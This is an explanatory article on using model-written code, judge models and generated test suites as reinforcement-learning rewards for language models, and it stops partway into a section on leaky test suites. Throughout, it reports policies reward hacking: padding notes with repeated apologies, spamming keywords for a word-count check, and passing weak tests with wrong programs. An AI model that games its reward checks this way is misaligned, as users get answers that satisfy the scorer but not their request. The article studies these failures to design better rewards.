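# Model-written judge code as a training reward: what it can check and where judge models do better

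## How an answer gets its reward, and what a program can see in it

Reinforcement learning is one of the later stages in training a language model, when the model can already write fluent text. The model answers many prompts, each answer receives a score (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

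When the prompt is an arithmetic problem, a few lines of code can score the answer by comparing it with the right number. Code can't score a letter or a piece of medical advice this way, so developers often use a judge model, a second language model that reads and rates each answer. With judge code, a language model instead writes a scoring program once, and the program then grades every answer without a model reading any of them. Programs cost little to run and people can inspect them, but it is unclear how much of what a user means can be expressed in code.

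Suppose a user types, "My colleague Ruth's father, Henry, has died. Write her a condolence note of under 120 words that mentions him by name, leaves religion out and sounds warm." A human reader can check a note against all four demands in a few seconds, but a program can check some of them far better than others.

### From four scores to one update

A common training algorithm for this kind of work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on maths problems. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares them with one another. If answer *i* has reward r_i, its advantage is

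A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. A positive advantage makes every token (word or piece of a word) in that answer likelier next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. Other terms in the algorithm keep each update small and stop the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 answers per question, but four are enough to show the arithmetic.

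Suppose the policy writes four notes to Ruth, and each note earns 0.25 points for every demand it meets. One note meets all four demands, two miss one each, and the last misses two. The rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.75 and a population standard deviation of about 0.177. The advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training pushes the policy towards the best note and away from the worst, while the two in the middle have no effect, even though each meets three of the four demands.

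Only differences in reward within the group count, so if all four notes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) show that with pass/fail rewards, the size of the update scales with √(k(G−k))/G when *k* of *G* answers pass. It is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group. From the solve rates of 215,608 maths problems, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

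That is a reason to give partial credit. If Ruth's note earned a point only for meeting all four demands, the rewards above would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages would be +1.73 for the perfect note and −0.58 for each of the others. A note with one fault would be treated the same as a note with two. If no note had been perfect, all four rewards would be 0 and the algorithm would have nothing to learn from. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a graded reward of this kind for programming tasks, where an attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 checks scores 0.25.

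Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences in score, which matters for the choice of scorer. Say a judge model rates the four notes 0.82, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.80. The advantages are again +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If those differences of a hundredth of a point came from randomness in the judge's sampling, the policy learns from them as strongly as it would from real differences in quality. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training a model for work that includes drafting and transactional tasks, describes screening judge-based rewards for this problem by comparing the spread of scores between answers with the judge's own noise. A deterministic program gives the same answer the same score every time, so its mistakes are consistent rather than random.

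### Verifiers, judge models and judge code

The oldest of the three sources is the hand-written verifier. A programmer decides how to recognise a correct answer for a whole family of tasks, such as by comparing final results in maths, running tests on submitted code, or applying a parser to structured output. Training on such checks is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview for general readers, Wolfe credits it with much of the recent progress in reasoning models, because a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a neural scorer. He adds that relying on automatic checks also limits the method to tasks with clear-cut answers. Nobody will hand-write a verifier for Ruth's note, because the next user will want something different, such as a wedding toast.

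A judge model with a rubric covers far more ground. A rubric is a list of requirements for a good answer, and each item on it is a criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of some 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, with a reference answer to draw on. In one version of their method the judge decides each criterion separately, and the reward is a weighted average:

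r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it does not, and w_j is the criterion's weight. The weight depended on the criterion's label, with 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls that the answer should avoid. If Ruth's user regards the length, the name and the absence of religion as essential and the warmth as important, a note that meets the three essential criteria but lacks warmth earns 3/3.7, or 0.81.

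In their other version, which did best, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. Compared with training on a judge that had no rubric, it brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Some of that gain comes from the reference answers. In a smaller experiment, a policy scored 31.7% on HealthBench after training with a judge that saw the reference answer but no rubric, 32.0% with model-written rubrics made without the reference, and 35.9% with rubrics that drew on it. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt also did worse, so the detail in the rubric seems to matter. The choice of judge matters too. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained one small model on the same data with five different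 judges and found a substantial spread in scores. Policies can also learn to exploit a judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers.

Judge code fits the same formula. Each c_j is a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns 0 or 1, and GRPO works the same way whether a model or a program computes it. Gunjal and colleagues treat the hand-written verifier as the special case with one criterion and an exact test. With judge code, a language model reads the prompt and writes the functions.

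Programs are attractive partly because they need fewer model calls. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt, so judging 7 to 20 criteria one at a time takes 112 to 320 verdicts per prompt in every pass. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a system that asks its judge for 25 scores per criterion and averages them, which makes the judge the slowest part of the pipeline. A program needs one model call to write it, plus any calls used to test it. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) makes the same argument for wireless networks and adds that a person can read and debug the reward logic.

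Model-written rewards had their first successes with simulated robots. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulation and a short task description, and had it write a reward function in Python. It produced 16 candidates per round for five rounds. Each working candidate was used to train a robot controller, and a separate fitness function measured how well the controller did the task. GPT-4 then revised the best candidate using a summary of the training figures. Across 29 tasks, the resulting rewards beat those of human experts 83% of the time, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, groups Eureka with two similar systems, Text2Reward and Language to Rewards. Simulated robots suit the idea unusually well. The reward for turning an object in a robot hand can read the object's rotation and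 its distance from the fingertips directly from the simulator, and the benchmark came with a fitness function, so researchers could detect a bad reward program when the robot failed the task. Researchers then applied the idea to the post-training of language models, where the program receives a string of text and there may be no fitness function at all. According to another survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), generated reward code has to compile, run and match the intent behind the words, and a computer can confirm the first two.

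### The condolence note in Python

For Ruth's note, a model might write something like this:

```python
import re

RELIGIOUS = {"god", "lord", "heaven", "pray", "prayers", "faith", "bless", "soul"}
WARM = {"sorry", "love", "kind", "miss", "remember", "thinking"}

def words(note):
    return re.findall(r"[a-z]+", note.lower())

def under_limit(note):
    return len(note.split()) < 120

def names_father(note):
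    return "henry" in words(note)

def no_religion(note):
    return not RELIGIOUS & set(words(note))

def warmth(note):
    return min(4, sum(w in WARM for w in words(note))) / 4
```

A program can check the word limit exactly once someone decides what counts as a word (here, anything between two spaces, so "well-loved" is one) and whether to include the greeting. Judge models do this kind of check badly. *Checklists* notes that language models struggle with discrete properties of text, such as whether the letter R occurs at least three times, so its system adds a program for these requirements. Even then, it averages the program's verdict, 0 or 100, with the judge's score. An over-long note that the judge rates at 80 would therefore get 40, while the program alone would have given it 0.

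Checking for the name is almost as easy. A program that splits the text at spaces and looks for "Henry" will reject a note that mentions "Henry's workshop", because "Henry's" stays one word. The version above avoids this by splitting at anything that isn't a letter. It only tests whether the name occurs, so a note that wrongly described Henry as Ruth's uncle would pass, though the policy would gain little by writing that.

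The program has trouble enforcing the ban on religion. It accepts "He is in a better place now, and one day you will see him again" because the sentence contains no word on the list. This is a false positive, a bad answer that passes. It also rejects the harmless sentence "Henry had such faith in his apprentices", which is a false negative. A longer list would reduce false positives but add false negatives. Adding "place" would catch the first sentence, but it would also reject a note that mentions Henry's place by the lake. If the father's name were Christian and that word were on the list, any note that earned the point for naming him would lose the point for avoiding religion.

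The *Checklists* paper cites earlier work in which false positives often hurt reinforcement learning more than false negatives. This may be because GRPO compares notes within a group. When a false negative denies one good note its reward, other good notes in the group may still earn theirs, whereas a false positive rewards a bad note, which the policy can then learn to repeat. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly reports the two error rates separately for each criterion, measured against the verdicts of a reference panel.

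Warmth has no list of words, and the function above only pretends that it does. It counts words that warm notes tend to contain. That count is a proxy feature, a quantity that a program can compute and that stands in for something it cannot. Compare two notes:

- "Henry taught me to solder in his garage the summer I had nowhere to be. I'm bringing dinner on Thursday."
- "Henry. Sorry, sorry, sorry, sorry."

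Both answers pass the checks for length, name and religion. The first scores 0 for warmth and the second scores 1, so with equal weights their rewards are 0.75 and 1. In a group of these two, the advantages are −1 and +1, and training moves the policy towards the second.

An untrained policy would hardly ever write the second note, but it can learn to gradually, because each additional "sorry" up to the fourth earns a little more reward. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing what the designers meant the score to measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a faulty check only adds noise when researchers use it to compare a fixed set of answers, but when they train on it, the policy has an incentive to exploit any systematic fault.

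Patching the function to count distinct words would defeat the four apologies, but "Sorry, love, miss, remember, Henry" would still get full marks. A test for complete sentences would require a slightly more elaborate cheat. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), reports a proof by Gupta and colleagues that for any fixed, finite set of criteria there is some true reward that the set misses completely. The proof shows that such a reward exists, not that warmth in a condolence note is an example, and it applies to a judge model's rubric as much as to code. Judge models can be hacked too. In early experiments for *Checklists*, where a judge model scored every item, the policy sometimes produced a high-level overview of the response it should have written, so the team added a requirement to every checklist that the response address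 the request directly.

### Three classes of criteria

Some criteria are *exactly decidable*, meaning that a correct program can check them without error from the text of the answer alone. Examples are word limits, required names, forbidden strings and output formats. Such criteria are also called hard constraints.

Others are *approximable by proxy*, meaning that a program can compute something that correlates with the quality in question. The religious word list and the count of warm words are both proxies for semantic constraints (requirements that depend on meaning), though one correlates much more closely than the other.

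The remaining criteria are *undecidable without a model or outside facts*. A program that doesn't use a language model cannot determine whether a note consoles Ruth or mostly dwells on the writer's own sadness, but a judge model has a fair chance. The soldering lesson is harder to judge because it makes for a warm note only if it happened. The policy may well have made it up, since it has no first-hand information about Henry, and neither does a judge model. A system could look up a claim about a public figure, but here only the user knows whether the lesson happened.

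Rewording a criterion can change its class. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the rubric-writing model to avoid vague words like "good" and "nice", draw clear pass/fail boundaries and prefer objective checks. "Sounds warm" would break those instructions. It might become "recalls something specific about Henry and offers practical help", which is easier to grade but is already a proxy for warmth before anyone writes any code. Some of the meaning is therefore lost when the rubric is written, and that loss also affects a judge model that works from the rubric.

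Several teams don't let a program check a proxy in place of the criterion itself. Yu and colleagues, who train models on images and text, divide criteria into "verifiable" and "fuzzy". For a verifiable criterion, a language model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or an option letter, and a fixed program compares it with the target. A judge handles everything else. They also forbid asking the extracting model whether the answer correctly describes, for example, a man in a red hat to the left of a bicycle, and then having the program confirm that the reply was "true". The program would then only be checking a model's opinion. Similarly, the *Checklists* prompt instructs the model to write code only when it is highly confident that a program can verify the requirement exactly. The reward library in *Thomson* has a program for comparing sets of overruled paragraphs, but it leaves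 even compliance with a prompt's constraints to a judge.

There is still a case for proxies, because judge models also make mistakes and each call costs money. GRPO uses only the differences between the rewards for answers to the same prompt, so a crude measure of warmth can give every note the wrong score and still rank four of them correctly. It is less certain how long the ranking will stay correct during training, because the link between "sorry" and warmth comes from notes by people who weren't trying to raise a score.

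## Checking explicit instructions: AutoIF and VerIF

Many prompts include hard constraints, such as a word limit, a ban on commas or a requirement to answer in JSON. Judge code should have its best chance of replacing a judge model when checking these constraints.

People wrote the best-known checkers of this kind by hand. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) picked 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, built 541 prompts around them, and edited each prompt manually. The result, IFEval, became the most popular benchmark for following precise instructions.

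Even these checks can give the wrong result. If a prompt asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a plain text comparison fails because of the added asterisks. IFEval therefore reports a loose score beside the strict one. The loose check tries every combination of removing formatting marks, the first line and the last line, and accepts the answer if any of the eight resulting versions passes. The email with the bold sentence then passes, but so does an answer that exceeds a word limit if removing its first or last line brings it within the limit. Zhou and colleagues concede that very few instructions are completely verifiable.

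### AutoIF: a model writes the checkers

Twenty-five types of instruction cover little of what users ask for. In *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024) had a language model invent more types and write the code to check them. Alibaba's Qwen team developed this system, AutoIF, and used it in training Qwen2-Instruct. AutoIF uses judge code to select training data rather than as the reward in GRPO.

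The team starts with a short list of handwritten instructions, each containing one constraint, and the model writes 100 variations on each. The team prompts the model for instructions about format that a Python function can easily check, and lists examples to avoid, such as using a metaphor in every sentence. This excludes most semantic constraints before the model writes any code.

For each instruction, the model then writes many candidate functions, along with test cases that pair a sample answer with the correct verdict. AutoIF runs every function on every test case. It discards functions that don't compile, functions that get half or more of the test cases wrong, and test cases that half or more of the functions get wrong. AutoIF keeps an instruction if at least one function and one test case remain.

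Suppose the instruction is to mention Henry by name, as in the condolence note. One function splits the text at everything that isn't a letter and looks for "henry". Another splits only at spaces, and a third looks for the letters "Henry" anywhere. The test cases are "Henry taught me to solder" and "I miss Henry's workshop", which should pass, and "Henryk sends his love", which should fail. The first function gets all three right. The second misses "Henry's" and the third accepts "Henryk", so each gets two out of three. AutoIF keeps all three functions, but this does little harm because it later accepts an answer only if more than half of the surviving functions pass it, and two functions with different faults rarely misjudge the same answer.

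Voting doesn't help when the functions share a fault, which is a real risk when one model writes all the functions and the test cases. One instruction in the paper is to write a five-line verse with a strict AABBA rhyme. The function that survived compares only the last character of each line, which doesn't test rhyme. It also checks the wrong pattern, AAABB, because it requires the first three characters to match and the last two to match. The paper prints an accepted verse whose lines end in "bright", "might", "false", "horse" and "course", which passes because the first three lines end in commas and the last two in full stops.

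AutoIF also uses back-translation to filter out functions that don't match their instruction. The model reads a function and writes the instruction it appears to enforce. A small classifier then compares this with the original instruction and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. AutoIF drops the contradictions, about 15% of samples. Dong and colleagues don't report how many functions failed cross-validation.

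Back-translation should catch a function that enforces a minimum where the instruction set a maximum, but it is much less likely to catch a function that omits part of the instruction. For the instruction "Keep your response under twenty words without sacrificing clarity", the surviving function checks that the answer has at most twenty words and isn't empty. It ignores clarity and allows one word too many. Yet any answer that follows the original instruction also has at most twenty words, so the original entails the back-translation and doesn't contradict it.

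Next, AutoIF attaches each surviving instruction to 16 real user queries and samples eight answers to each combination. Some combinations make no sense, such as a request for a news article with a limit of two words. No function can detect this, so although AutoIF is built around code, it uses a judge model to rate how well each answer responds to the query and drops any answer rated below 8 out of 10. Only 26% to 34% of samples passed, depending on which model ran the pipeline.

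The filters account for most of the benefit. With Qwen2-72B running the pipeline, training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's loose IFEval score from 43.6% to 46.6%. Removing cross-validation lowered the score by 1.6 points, removing back-translation lowered it by 0.8, and removing every quality filter lowered it by 2.2, which leaves a gain of less than a point.

When GPT-4 ran the pipeline instead, the IFEval score rose to 59.5%. On FollowBench, where a judge model grades more open-ended constraints, the score rose from 52.3% to 56.6% with Qwen2-72B but only to 55.7% with GPT-4. The stronger model mainly helped with constraints that code can check, though GPT-4 also wrote the sample answers, so the gain can't be credited entirely to better checkers.

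### From selecting data to rewarding answers

AutoIF's best results came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, compared DPO with GRPO using the same prompts and checkers. Starting from the same model, DPO reached 79.7% on IFEval and GRPO 89.7%. They point out that pairs are hard to build for difficult prompts because hardly any sampled answers meet every constraint, whereas GRPO can use the checkers' results on whatever the model writes.

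In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) used model-written checkers as a GRPO reward and gave the remaining constraints to a judge model. They built 22,000 training prompts averaging 6.2 constraints each. To keep the constraints realistic, they had a model describe requirements that each existing answer already met. A script added the length limits.

In VerIF, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a Python function to check each hard constraint. The team reviewed these functions by hand and found almost no errors, which is plausible because a typical function only counts the words in an answer and compares the total with a number such as 800. During training, QwQ-32B judged whether answers met the semantic constraints, which the paper calls soft. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before giving its verdict.

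VerIF used code to check hard constraints, such as length and keywords, and a judge model to check soft ones, such as style and content. The paper's main text classes format as a hard constraint, but the appendix classes it as soft because programs struggle to check some formats, such as a required hierarchy of headings. By the appendix's count, 77.7% of the constraints are soft, which is a high share for a dataset about explicit constraints and limits what code alone could have contributed.

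The reward is

r = (h + s) / 2

where h is 1 if the answer passes every hard check and s is 1 if the judge finds every soft constraint satisfied. The reward can therefore only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and an answer that misses one soft constraint out of five does no better than one that misses all five. Judging all the soft constraints in one call saves time. Even so, scoring a batch of 512 answers took about 180 seconds with eight GPUs running the judge, or roughly 80% of each training step.

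Before training, Peng and colleagues tested the scorers on pairs of answers in which one followed the instructions better. When the worse answer broke a hard constraint, code identified the better one 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B 31.5%. For soft constraints the figures were 13.2% and 48.1%. They then trained the same starting model, Tülu 3 SFT, with different rewards:

| Reward during training | IFEval (strict) | Multi-IF (third turn) | CFBench |
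|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code on hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| QwQ-32B on soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| QwQ-32B on all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| Code on hard, QwQ-32B on soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| Code on hard, Qwen2.5-72B on soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |

Multi-IF tests instruction following over several turns and in several languages, and CFBench covers a broad range of constraint types. Using both scorers gave the best result on two of the three benchmarks. When trained with the code scorer alone, the policy improved on IFEval but scored four points below the starting model on CFBench.

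More surprisingly, using QwQ-32B to judge every constraint beat using code alone by seven points on IFEval, which is itself scored by programs. The comparison isn't quite fair to code, since the code-only run ignored more than three quarters of the constraints. Still, having code check the hard constraints instead of QwQ-32B added only 2.8 points, while replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge lowered the score by 7.6 points. The team also used IFEval to choose which training checkpoint to keep, so small differences in IFEval scores don't mean much.

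In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) also found that a policy can learn hard constraints without code. They trained it on checklists that a judge model scored item by item, and its IFEval score rose by up to 11.1 points. A judge that miscounts words may still be right often enough to teach the policy to respect a word limit. For hard constraints, the main reasons to use code are therefore lower cost and greater consistency, with a modest gain in accuracy.

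### Constraints that were not in the training data

A policy trained on a fixed list of constraints might learn to follow only those constraints. To test this, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 58 constraints that don't appear in IFEval. They wrote some themselves, collected others from users, and kept only those they could easily pair with a Python function. One constraint requires twice as many statements as questions, and another requires each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. When they published IFBench in July 2025, leading models that did well on IFEval scored below 50% on it.

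They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with GRPO on IFEval's constraints and 29 new ones. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. So the training carries over to constraints the policy has never seen, though unevenly. Scores on IFBench's word-level constraints rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, while scores on its counting constraints rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%.

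Some of what the policy learns is specific to the constraint values in its training prompts. A policy trained on prompts that allowed 20 to 40 sentences did worse on test prompts that allowed 1 to 20 than a policy trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked at least as well as training on the test range alone.

People curated the checkers in both benchmarks, and Pyatkin and colleagues curated the 29 new training checkers, so their results show what a policy can learn from carefully written code. Model-written checkers add errors of their own, such as the rhyme check that compared punctuation.

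The gains seem to carry over much less to constraints that no program can check. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained Qwen3 and Tülu 3 models in five configurations on the multi-constraint data released with IFBench, with code as the only reward. On three benchmarks that use rubrics, the trained models did better than the same models without this training in only 14 of 45 comparisons. In a typical case, the score of Qwen3-1.7B in its reasoning mode on one benchmark's format constraints, the category closest to the training data, rose from 51.5 to 55.1, but its utility score fell from 54.9 to 50.9.

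This fits the drop on CFBench when VerIF used only code. AutoIF's gain on FollowBench is evidence to the contrary, but a judge model had already removed unhelpful answers from AutoIF's training data.

### What happens to the rest of the answer

A checker for a keyword or a word limit doesn't test whether the answer addresses the request. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a user who asks what price would maximise a flower shop's profit and wants the answer to contain certain keywords, run to at least 972 words and highlight six sections. The over-trained policy replied by repeating the keywords in bold over and over. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to general requests, their Tülu 3 model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after training.

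Yoon and colleagues measured the trade-off on IFBench. Averaged over their five configurations, training with code alone as the reward raised constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 44.9%, while a judge model's rating of how well the answers dealt with the request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Current frontier models that satisfy more constraints also tend to get lower ratings. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was told to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, it returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". Three judge models gave this an average of 2.0, and gave its answer to the same request without the constraint 9.3.

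Part of the loss is unavoidable, because some of these constraints make a good answer nearly impossible. For example, it is hard to write a usable tiramisu recipe without repeating a word. To see how much of the loss comes from the training, Yoon and colleagues looked at prompts where the policy failed the constraints before training and passed them afterwards. Ratings on those prompts dropped by 2.05 points with code alone as the reward, but only by 0.28 with CALIF, a reward they designed. The policy trained with CALIF also satisfied fewer constraints overall (34.6%), so it may have succeeded mainly on the easier ones. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the loss was avoidable.

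CALIF relies on the fact that a sensible answer should look fairly likely to a language model that sees only the request. It takes the policy as it was before training and computes the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

ℓ(y) = (1/|y|) Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the request without its constraints, and y_t is the token at position t of the answer. Rewarding a high ℓ directly also leads to hacking, because repeated phrases are very predictable. CALIF therefore compares ℓ with its values for two answers from the untrained policy, one written with the constraints and one without. An answer between these two values gets a bonus of 0.1 if it passes any of the checks. An answer below the range gets the ordinary code reward, and an answer above it gets zero. Average quality stayed at 4.6 under this scheme, without a judge model in the training loop.

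Pyatkin and colleagues had already tried adding a separate reward model's score to the result of the code check. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back to 30%, erasing most of the gain on unseen constraints.

Recent training recipes tend to follow VerIF in handling constraints that code can check separately from the rest. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses Python functions for programmable criteria and a judge model for other criteria, such as whether a reply avoids shellfish after the user mentioned an allergy in the first turn. *STAIF* (2026) trains on the two kinds of constraint separately, with preference data for the soft ones and verifiable rewards for the hard ones. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) changes the task by having the model draft a document from an outline, with constraints on particular sections. The scoring covers the draft as well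 as the constraints.

*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that in staged training, optimizing for one verifier can make the answers that a later objective would reward too rare to sample, even if the policy still has the underlying ability. For example, if a policy has learnt to answer every constrained request with a string of keywords, the group sampled in a later stage may contain no helpful answer for a helpfulness reward to reinforce.

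## Generated tests for programs, and what training does with a faulty check

A keyword check can pass an answer that ignores the request, as it did with the flower shop. A check on a program can do better by running the program on an input and comparing the output with the right one. If a user wants a function that sorts a list, a program that only looks like a sorting function will soon fail a test. Researchers who train models to code often give a program a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

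Someone still has to choose the inputs, and a program can pass a hundred tests and still fail on an input nobody thought to try. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding up the distances from every node to the root in a tree whose branches have lengths. The obvious program walks from each node to the root, adding the lengths. Random trees are shallow, so with 100,000 nodes this takes on the order of a million steps. If the tree is one long chain, it takes about five billion, and the program exceeds the time limit in a programming competition. A suite of random trees would almost never include a chain, so it would accept the slow program.

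### Building a test suite

HardTestGen is a system in which a language model, GPT-4o, writes code that produces test inputs for competition problems. Take a problem that gives a list of numbers and asks whether any two of them add up to zero. The system can produce inputs in four ways:

- The model writes ten small inputs itself, in the style of the examples in the problem statement.
- The model writes a function that returns a random valid input, and the system runs it 20 times.
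- If the problem has only a few possible outputs, the model instead writes a separate random function for each output. Short random lists of large numbers rarely contain a pair that adds up to zero, so without this step a program that always prints "No" might pass.
- The model describes some flawed solutions, such as one that tries every pair, and writes functions whose inputs should make them fail or run out of time.

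The model also writes a validator, a function that discards inputs that break the problem's rules. To get the expected outputs, the system runs up to eight human-written solutions on every input, and it accepts their outputs if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The model therefore has to guess which inputs matter without having to work out the right answer. This limits the method to problems that someone has already solved. He and colleagues dropped about a third of the problems they collected because those had no known solution. The final dataset has 26,600 problems, and the model calls cost an average of $0.23 per problem.

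### How many rewarded programs are correct

A test suite's precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct programs that it accepts. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs, of which 20% are correct, and the suite accepts 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 190 correct programs and 80 wrong ones earn a reward, so only 70% of the rewarded programs are correct. If the suite accepts 2% of the wrong programs instead, only 16 of them pass, and precision rises to 92%. In general,

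precision = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

where p is the share of programs that are correct, a is the share of correct programs that the suite accepts, and b is the share of wrong programs that it accepts.

Rejecting correct programs lowers precision much less. If the first suite accepted only 80% of the correct programs, its precision would fall from 70% to 67%. Precision falls far more on harder problems. When only 2% of the policy's programs are correct, the first suite's precision drops to 16% and the second's to 49%, even though neither suite has changed.

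The same pattern appears in He and colleagues' measurements. They sampled programs from three models on 1,253 problems and compared each suite's verdicts with those of the competitions' official tests. These are the results for the weakest of the three models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with TACO and CodeContests as earlier datasets of competition problems:

| Tests | Precision, average over difficulty levels | Precision, hardest problems | Recall, average |
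|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 17.8% | 79.0% |
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 10.8% | 86.0% |
| HardTestGen, inputs written directly by the model | 42.4% | 8.0% | 92.3% |
| The same, plus random inputs | 64.7% | 47.7% | 92.0% |
| The same, plus inputs aimed at flawed solutions | 79.2% | 55.9% | 91.7% |

The inputs the model wrote directly made the weakest suite in the table. When the model instead wrote programs to generate the inputs, precision nearly doubled and recall fell by less than a point.

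He and colleagues report that, on programs written by models, HardTestGen's precision was 11.22 percentage points higher overall than that of existing tests. On programs written by people, its precision was slightly lower than TACO's (79.1% against 81.5%), although it accepted far more of the correct programs. He and colleagues suggest that the advantage is larger for models because models more often write programs that work but are too slow. Of the incorrect programs, 30.0% of those written by models exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of those written by people.

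He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with HardTestGen's. On 105 problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, the model solved 38.5% at the first attempt before training, 37.0% after training on TACO's tests and 39.4% after training on HardTestGen's. The two trained models differ by fewer than three problems. The difference is clearer in the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts, which rose from 56.2% to 57.1% with TACO's tests and to 64.8% with HardTestGen's.

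*Themis*, a system Ye, Liu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, uses much the same design, with model-written validators and input generators and outputs from reference solutions. Because running every test during training takes a lot of computation, the team also cut each suite to about 20 tests. They had models of different sizes write faulty solutions and kept the tests that exposed the faults. With DeepSeek-R1 writing the generators, the shortened suites caught 94.7% of wrong programs, against 89.3% for TACO's original tests. The team produced these wrong programs in the same way as those it used to choose the tests, so the figure may overstate how well the shortened suites work. Four 7-billion-parameter models scored between 0.6 and 1.4 points higher on LiveCodeBench when trained with Themis's tests than with TACO's.

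Ye and colleagues also show that weak tests can keep a model from learning much in training. They trained a model on 10,000 problems from KodCode, a synthetic dataset, and so many wrong programs passed that the average reward soon approached 1. In nearly every group, all the programs then received the same reward, so their advantage in GRPO was zero. The model's LiveCodeBench score rose only from 15.9% to 16.4%. Removing the easy and thinly tested problems raised it to 17.5%, and adding tests from Themis raised it to 19.4%.

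### Problems with more than one right output

Comparing outputs works only if there is one right output. Suppose a problem gives the list 3, 7, 4, 6 and asks for any two numbers that add up to ten. If the reference solution prints "3 7", a plain comparison rejects "4 6". A checker can instead confirm that both numbers come from the list and add up to ten. Competition organisers call such a program a special judge. He et al. had GPT-4o write such comparison functions for 25.4% of their problems.

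In *ScaleBox*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a model classify 34,757 programming problems. It marked 14.57% as needing one of these checkers, mostly because several outputs were valid, and in the other cases because the answer was a decimal number with some allowed error. On those problems, plain comparison rejected 59.01% of the correct solutions. In ScaleBox, a model writes each missing checker, and the system tests it on a correct solution and on empty or known-wrong outputs. If the checker misjudges any of these, the model writes a new one.

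The resulting checkers still make many mistakes. On 27 difficult problems, checkers written by four models accepted 90.0% to 96.3% of correct submissions and rejected 84.2% to 88.5% of incorrect ones. The rates for DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote the checkers used for training, were 90.0% and 86.5%. At those rates, if a fifth of a policy's programs were correct, only 63% of the programs its checkers accepted would be correct.

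Even so, the checkers improved training. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,200 problems whose reference solutions failed the plain comparison but passed the new checker. Its score on one version of LiveCodeBench rose from 25.1% to 27.2% with plain comparison and to 33.2% with the checkers. Plain comparison probably gave so few rewards on these problems that many groups of sampled solutions scored all zeros. If so, even an unreliable checker is an improvement. Checkers should also help most on these problems. On the full set of 26,000, they added about one point on that version of the benchmark and two on a later one.

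### Training on a suite that accepts wrong programs

A test suite's mistakes are consistent, so they don't average out over training the way random errors do. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites work in which random errors in up to 15% of verdicts did little harm to training, and then tests the effect of persistent errors in a suite that researchers use.

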